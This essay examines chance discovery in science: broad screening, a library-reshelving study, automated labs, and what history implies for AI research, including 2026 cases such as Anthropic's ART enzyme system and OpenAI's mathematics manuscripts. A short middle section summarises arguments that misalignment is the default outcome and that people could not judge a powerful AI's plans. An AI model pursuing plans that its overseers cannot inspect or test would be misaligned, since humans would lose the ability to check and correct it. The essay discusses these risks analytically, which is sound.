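Running more experiments helps when researchers are looking for something rare and their test can detect it. Companies screened about 10 million soil microbes to find daptomycin, and a smaller search would probably have missed it. But a test that measures only how tightly compounds bind to one protein cannot reveal that one of them also makes hair grow, no matter how many are tested. Many surprises in astronomy have likewise come from observing in new ways.

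An experiment that measures several things at once can reveal problems that a narrower one would miss, as happened in the development of drugs that reduce stomach acid. James Black's team worked on these drugs in the early 1970s, and the chemist Brian Warrington, a member of the team, later described the work to Scannell. The team tested some compounds in live animals, which let them measure stomach acid, the drug's progress through the body and its side effects together. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds. But the team could see if a compound that blocked the right receptor failed in some other way, whereas early target-based projects often discovered such failures too late to fix them.

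Breadth also improves accuracy when different tests go wrong for different reasons. Suppose researchers average *k* tests, each with correlation *r* with benefit to patients and correlation *c* with each of the others. The correlation of the average with benefit is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If four tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with benefit and are so similar that *c* is 0.8, averaging them raises the correlation only to 0.54. If their errors are independent, *c* is 0.25 and the correlation rises to 0.76. Scannell calls such independent errors "uncorrelated wrongness". He cofounded a company, Etheros, after seeing that a group of compounds had protected nerve cells against many kinds of damage in macaques, pigs, rats and mice, so he has a stake in the argument. Good results in many animals do not prove that a drug works in people.

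Scannell and Bosley add that an extra test can make decisions worse. This happens if its results mostly match those of an earlier test but poorly predict effects in patients, because researchers then reject good compounds without getting much better at spotting bad ones.

### Moving the journals

Economists and management researchers got a rare chance to study noticing on a large scale when libraries changed how they shelved journals. Many North American research libraries used to shelve journals alphabetically by title, but if the title included an organisation's name, they shelved the journal under that name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore under A. New cataloguing rules, which most libraries adopted around 1981, moved it to J. Researchers who went to fetch it now walked past different journals, some on subjects unrelated to medicine.

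Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023), in *Serendipity in Science*, used this to test whether chance encounters with unfamiliar work make researchers more innovative. They found that 601 of 9,750 English-language journals had an organisation's name in the title, then examined 2,398,026 papers from 1978 to 1997 by researchers at 115 universities in the United States and Canada.

The move seemed to change what people read. Nahm and colleagues found that researchers who had cited one of the moved journals in 1977 had, by 1983, become more likely to cite the journals next to its new position and less likely to cite those next to its old one. In the years after a university's library made the change, its researchers were also 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before (the average was about 69%).

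The team counted a paper as innovative if later papers cited it but not the earlier work it drew on, because it then seemed to have replaced that work. By this measure, the new shelving had no statistically significant effect on the average researcher.

The effect seemed to depend on the researcher. Nahm and colleagues called researchers "open" if they had often cited work outside their main field. After the change, the rate at which the most open researchers published innovative papers rose by 3.3 percentage points relative to that of the least open, or about 8% of the average rate. Researchers who had published mostly in one field became less likely than others to cite unfamiliar journals, perhaps because they relied on papers they already had when the familiar journals became harder to find.

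Nahm and colleagues conclude that the "prepared mind" of Pasteur's saying is an open mind more than an experienced one. Their evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. They could find the exact year of the change for only 49 of the 115 libraries, and assumed 1981 for the rest. They got similar results when they left out the libraries with an assumed date, but 31 of the 49 had also made the change in 1981. Because so many libraries changed at once, the effect of the shelves is hard to separate from anything else that helped open-minded researchers during the 1980s, such as the growth of interdisciplinary fields.

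The study shows most clearly that people who come across unfamiliar work use some of it. It provides little evidence that chance encounters make researchers more innovative in general, and an innovative citation pattern is not the same as a discovery.

### What automated laboratories keep

Automation can increase the number of experiments without widening what is measured or helping anyone notice something odd. A typical screening robot measures one thing about each compound, such as how brightly a sample glows, and flags those above a set level. The computer may keep every reading, but the readings don't show whether a compound formed odd crystals or killed the cells in an unusual way. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin because he noticed that his hands tasted sweet, which no screening robot would have recorded.

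Automated laboratories can also measure much more than a person would. Cell Painting, a method developed at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, uses six dyes to stain eight parts of a cell. Software measures about 1,500 features of each cell, including the size, shape and texture of these parts. Researchers can return to the images later with questions they did not have when they ran the experiment.

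Measuring more things also produces more false alarms. Suppose software flags any feature whose value is so extreme that it would occur by chance only once in 1,000 measurements. If 1,500 features are measured for each compound, a compound that does nothing will get 1.5 flags on average, and 100,000 such compounds will get about 150,000. Researchers can follow up only a small fraction of these, so they still have to decide which ones look interesting.

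Thompson and Copeland (2023), in *Serendipity in research and development*, call the practice of keeping every result "hoarding the haystacks". Digital storage has made this cheap, but they warn that somebody still has to search the data and recognise what is valuable. Researchers under pressure to finish quickly may have no time to pursue an outlier. Thompson and Copeland see little reason to think that directed research produces fewer odd results than curiosity-driven research. Any difference is in how free researchers are to follow them up.

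People sometimes notice things that nobody has programmed a computer to look for. Ponti, Skarpeti and Kestemont (2022), in *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity*, give the example of Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sorted images of about a million galaxies by shape. Some volunteers noticed small green blobs, which turned out to be an unusual kind of galaxy now called Green Peas. Their task was only to classify shapes, but they saw the images in colour and could discuss them with each other.

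A scoring system can discourage unexpected discoveries. Ponti and colleagues report that in Foldit, an online game in which players work out how proteins fold, expected solutions tend to score higher than unusual ones. A player with a promising but unusual solution has to keep working on it despite a low score. An automated laboratory that always pursues its highest-scoring result would drop such a solution early.

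Software can also make an odd result look like an expected one. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix and heat powders, and software to identify the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the results and concluded that the software had misidentified most of the products and that none of them was new. They could check because the team had published its X-ray data.

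Even a surprise that researchers record and follow up can mislead them. During the trials of the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine, a contractor accidentally supplied some doses at half strength, and regulators let the researchers study both strengths. Thompson and Copeland recount that the vaccine was about 90% effective in volunteers who had a half dose followed by a full one, compared with 62% in those who had two full doses. They add that AstraZeneca's head of research called the result serendipitous. But many volunteers in the half-dose group had also waited longer for their second dose, and a later analysis suggested that this longer gap explained most of the difference.

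## What the record implies for research done by AI

People use the history of discovery to predict how AI systems will do research. One argument is that major advances have usually needed an unanticipated solution, so an AI system that cured a disease would need one too, and the people who set the task could not tell it which steps to take. OpenAI describes medical history similarly, writing that each advance "opened possibilities that the earlier view could not imagine". Its examples include the anatomy of Vesalius in 1543 and the cell theory of the 19th century, which changed how doctors understood the whole body. Captopril and Salk's polio vaccine required much smaller changes in understanding.

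### Tasks that people can define only by their outcome

Barnett and Gillen (2024) write in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that such work is hard because only a few of the many possible sequences of actions succeed. Someone can teach another person to bake a cake by listing every step. Nobody can list the steps for curing cancer, but people can describe success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

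They add that obstacles in this kind of work are "not predictable in advance" and often differ from earlier ones. For example, a researcher may lack a skill and have to learn it or find an approach that does not need it. Nobody can write down responses to unpredictable obstacles beforehand, so a capable AI would have to work out its own.

Their examples of projects on this scale include the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and the development of quantum mechanics. The Manhattan Project supports their point about unforeseen obstacles, since nobody at Los Alamos expected reactor-made plutonium to rule out the planned bomb design. But the physicists replaced that design with one that a few of them had been studying since 1943, so the solution to an unforeseen obstacle is sometimes already under study. The examples also differ in how much people knew at the start. The genome project's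 leaders could name their method in 1990, but no physicist in 1890 could have named quantum mechanics even as a goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Gillen wrote their report, has made related claims. In essays from 2008, he pointed out that anyone who could predict every move of a chess program would play as well as it does. A weaker player can predict that the program will win, but not how. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that a powerful AI would consider options that people do not, and that people could not tell from its plans whether the consequences would be good.

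The chess argument is sound but shows less than it seems to, because a weaker player who cannot predict the next move still knows what kinds of move are possible. The surprise is about the result, as with Paul Ehrlich's compound 606, rather than about the route, as with an unanticipated solution. Yudkowsky's later claim is much stronger, and whether it holds depends on what tests people can run before they act on a plan.

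### How much faster could discoveries come?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He estimates that biology gets perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

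His first reason is that a few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. He adds that many "could have been made" years earlier, and that most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. On this view, many of the missing ideas are connections between facts that somebody already knows.

The evidence for Amodei's view that greater skill would speed up discovery is mixed. Scientists who make one big discovery attract money and talented students, which could explain a second discovery even if they have no unusual skill. Hindsight also makes delays look easier to avoid than they were. For CRISPR, Amodei's main example, better luck and more interest might have saved only two to four years of the 25-year delay. Sulfanilamide and cisplatin support him better, because both existed for decades before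 anyone tried them as drugs. But a clever researcher in 1910 would have needed some reason to pick sulfanilamide from thousands of other compounds, or a cheap way to test them all.

Amodei accepts that experiments limit the pace, which is partly why he predicts a tenfold gain and not a hundredfold one. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty thinks the speed of experiments is probably the biggest bottleneck in biology. Biologists often cannot tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. When researchers deleted the gene *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the others seemed normal. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

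A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *s* of a project's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, while the experiments take as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If thinking takes up half of a research project's time and AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the project finishes about twice as fast. It can finish ten times as fast only if thinking takes up more than 90% of the time.

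The formula assumes that the AI runs the same experiments in the same order, which Amodei would dispute. He expects AI to choose better experiments, run many at once and invent faster methods. Better choices could save a lot of time, given how few of GlaxoSmithKline's antibiotic screens produced a promising compound. He also argues that clinical trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. Imatinib's history fits this argument, because the drug worked so well that the FDA approved it within three years of its first trial. But even a perfect drug for preventing dementia would need a trial long enough for untreated people to develop dementia.

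### From a quarter of drugs to three-quarters of projects

Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues traced 24.1% of drugs to an accident, and Thagard found chance in about 25% of 100 famous discoveries. These figures do not show how often AI would need something unforeseen, because both counts include only successes and record whether an accident happened, not whether the discovery needed one. For example, Blumberg found the hepatitis B antigen by accident while Alfred Prince was finding it on purpose.

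The same figure looks very different for a project with several steps. If each of *n* steps has a chance *p* of involving something unforeseen, and the steps are independent, then the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five steps and a 24% chance for each, this comes to 1 − 0.76⁵, or 75%. The table also shows the result for 5.8%, the share of drugs that had an accident of their own, and for 17%, the share in the largest count of major discoveries.

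| Chance for each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 17% | 61% | 84% | 98% |
| 24% | 75% | 94% | More than 99% |

These percentages are shares of finished drugs or discoveries, each of which took many steps, so they don't measure how often a single step involves a surprise. The 24% also includes drugs whose own development involved no accident but which were derived from a drug that did. Surprises at different steps are probably not independent either, because a project in a poorly understood field is likely to meet several. In the extreme case, where either all five steps involve a surprise or none does, the chance of a surprise stays at 24%.

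The calculation also assumes a single route. The Manhattan Project paid for several and needed only one to work. If a project can try three independent routes of five steps each, there is a 58% chance that at least one involves nothing unforeseen. If planned work could have replaced half of the accidents, the chance that a single five-step route needs an accident falls from 75% to 47%.

A large project will therefore probably run into something its planners did not expect. But none of these counts measured how often such a project will need an idea its planners could not have had.

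### Surprises that people can inspect

Many of the surprises in medicine came from observation. Mould cleared a ring on Fleming's plate, Rosenberg's bacteria grew into threads, and tuberculosis patients on iproniazid became lively and sociable. Nobody had predicted these effects, but other people could look at them and try to repeat them. If an AI system came across a similar effect, it could show people the physical evidence.

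Other surprises began as one person's idea. An idea can be very hard to foresee and still be fairly easy to test. Once Lauterbur had thought of his plan for MRI, others could check it with pencil and paper. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in which it played a move that expert commentators first took for a mistake.

AI sometimes proposes an approach that people did not choose but readily accept. In the Virtual Lab, a Stanford project, AI agents planned how to design nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, that would bind to new variants of the Covid-19 virus. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’* quotes John Pak, whose group worked on the project, calling the agents' plan "quite creative" but "very reasonable". The researchers made 92 of the designs and found two that bound better to recent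 variants.

History offers little guidance about solutions that people cannot understand even after seeing them, because human discoverers had to persuade their colleagues, and ideas that nobody else could understand mostly disappeared. But doctors have often used treatments such as lithium and Prontosil without knowing how they worked, because they could see what happened to patients. They could also start with a few patients and stop if something went wrong. Yudkowsky's warning applies most to plans that nobody can try on a small scale first.

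### Antibiotics and a lung drug

The four questions about aim, route, result and use give different answers for different discoveries made with AI.

| Discovery | Aim foreseen? | Route foreseen? | Result foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin, an antibiotic, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Not which compound | Yes |
| Rentosertib, a lung drug, 2025 trial | Yes | Yes, apart from the target | Hoped for | Yes |
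| Anthropic's enzyme system, 2026 | Only loosely | Mostly | No | No use known yet |
| OpenAI's mathematics, 2026 | Yes, if people chose the problems | Hard to tell | Not always | Mostly none in view |

In 2020, a team at MIT led by James Collins and Regina Barzilay trained a neural network on about 2,300 compounds that they had tested on *E. coli*. The network ranked about 6,000 compounds that researchers had studied for other diseases. The team tested 99 of the highest-ranked compounds, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One was a former candidate diabetes drug with a chemical structure very different from those of existing antibiotics. The team named it halicin, and it cleared infections with two dangerous bacteria in mice.

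The search that found halicin followed much the same plan as Waksman's search through soil microbes. The neural network saved the team nearly 6,000 tests, but a screening robot could have done those tests fairly quickly, so the discovery did not depend on AI.

AI matters more when there are too many candidates to test. In 2025 Collins's group used software to generate more than 36 million possible compounds, most of which nobody had made before. The group made 24 of them, and seven worked against bacteria. One attacks gonorrhoea through a protein that no existing antibiotic targets. SyntheMol, a Stanford program, proposes only molecules that chemists should be able to make from available ingredients. Researchers made 58 of them, and six worked. None of the compounds from either project is an approved drug yet, and GlaxoSmithKline's experience shows how much can go wrong before approval.

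Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got further. The disease scars the lungs for unknown reasons. Insilico Medicine used software to look for proteins that might drive it, and chose a kinase called TNIK, which biologists knew mainly from cancer research. Other software proposed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made fewer than 80 before choosing one. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, the amount of air that people could breathe out rose by an average of 98 mL over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 mL on placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, and the margins of error overlapped, so a larger trial could still find no benefit.

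Few people would have named TNIK as a target for this disease. But once the software ranked it highly, researchers could test it in cells and animals before giving the drug to people.

### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen thesis

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. According to the announcement, restriction enzymes, Taq polymerase and CRISPR all began with scientists noticing something odd in nature. Anthropic wanted to see whether its AI model, Claude, could notice such things systematically.

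Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

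Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why an ordinary search might have missed the pattern. Search programs sort sequences by features that people choose beforehand, so they overlook sequences that are odd in other ways. Experts can spot those oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. According to the team's records, Claude found the pattern by reading the DNA directly. A screening robot that measures one thing per compound has the same weakness as an ordinary search, so if the account is right, Claude's way of noticing oddities is a real advance over both.

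Part of the system was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had described the enzyme in one virus and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats in that DNA and link them to a neighbouring gene.

Even that may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". His group had worked on the system for four years, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN, in the report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken the work, which the company has denied.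 He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

If Claude found ART independently, this is a multiple discovery like those Merton collected. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Human researchers were therefore close to this result or already had it, and AI mainly made the search faster. If Mestre's work influenced Claude, the case is weaker evidence that AI can notice things on its own. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without knowing what data Anthropic used to train the model.

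Nobody yet knows what ART does. Experiments by Anthropic's scientists suggest that the repeats produce separate short RNAs during infection, but not that the system can edit genes. In Merton's terms, the repeats were unanticipated and arguably anomalous, but nobody can yet say whether they are strategic. CRISPR's repeats eventually led to a major tool, but other families of repeats have not. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, told CNN that AI is good at a "needle in a haystack search" but less good at an "imaginative breakthrough".

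Anthropic had expressed a similar view earlier in the year. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* that the company thought AI agents might matter more for the unglamorous parts of research than for big breakthroughs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove without knowing how to prove it, and they don't have to wait for experiments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard some problems are for computers to solve. Another manuscript contains a claimed answer to an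 algebra question from the 1940s.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, though OpenAI may have left out some easier successes. Histories of discovery almost never include the failures, so even this rough figure is useful. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

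Many of the proofs remain unchecked. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean version is strong evidence that the logic is sound, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

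Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the true error rate, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

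It is hard to say how many of these proofs took an unexpected route, because nobody recorded beforehand how they expected the problems to be solved, and OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Some of the answers contradicted what experts had believed. Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised questions. They suspected that the model had posed some of them itself, which would mean that people did not choose even the aim in those cases.

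Some of the manuscripts come close to being solutions that people cannot follow even after seeing them, and the historical record contains little evidence about such solutions. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that at a journal "it would have gone straight into the bin". Bad writing may be the cause, and a clearer version might show a familiar method. A proof checked in Lean would let him trust the result in the meantime, but it would not give him an idea to use on the next problem.

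A result can also seem new only because few people know the earlier work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found published solutions. The problems were listed as open on a website only because its owner did not know of a solution. Finding those papers was still useful, much as Burke's tip was to Penzias and Wilson.

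AI has since solved some Erdős problems that really were open. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that AI now solves several a month, and that most recent discoveries with AI have come in areas where people can check the answer fairly quickly. This may be partly because developers can train a model on such problems by rewarding correct answers. HIV vaccines are at the other extreme, because checking one takes a large trial in people.
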